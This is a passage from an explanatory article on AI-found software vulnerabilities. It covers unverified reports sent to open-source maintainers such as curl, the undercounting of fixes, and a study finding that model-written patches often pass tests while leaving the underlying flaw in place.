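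One way around this is to send findings out unchecked. Poireault reports that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive every finding. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Results from one project can't disprove that overall figure, but they do show that the reports sent to curl needed checking.

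The count of 217 probably understates what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the register covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Some open-source repairs may also be missing. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* noted earlier in the year that not every fix gets a public notice, and that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it also reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

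People would still be needed if models wrote the repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated security flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer who relied on the tests would have marked the flaw as fixed.
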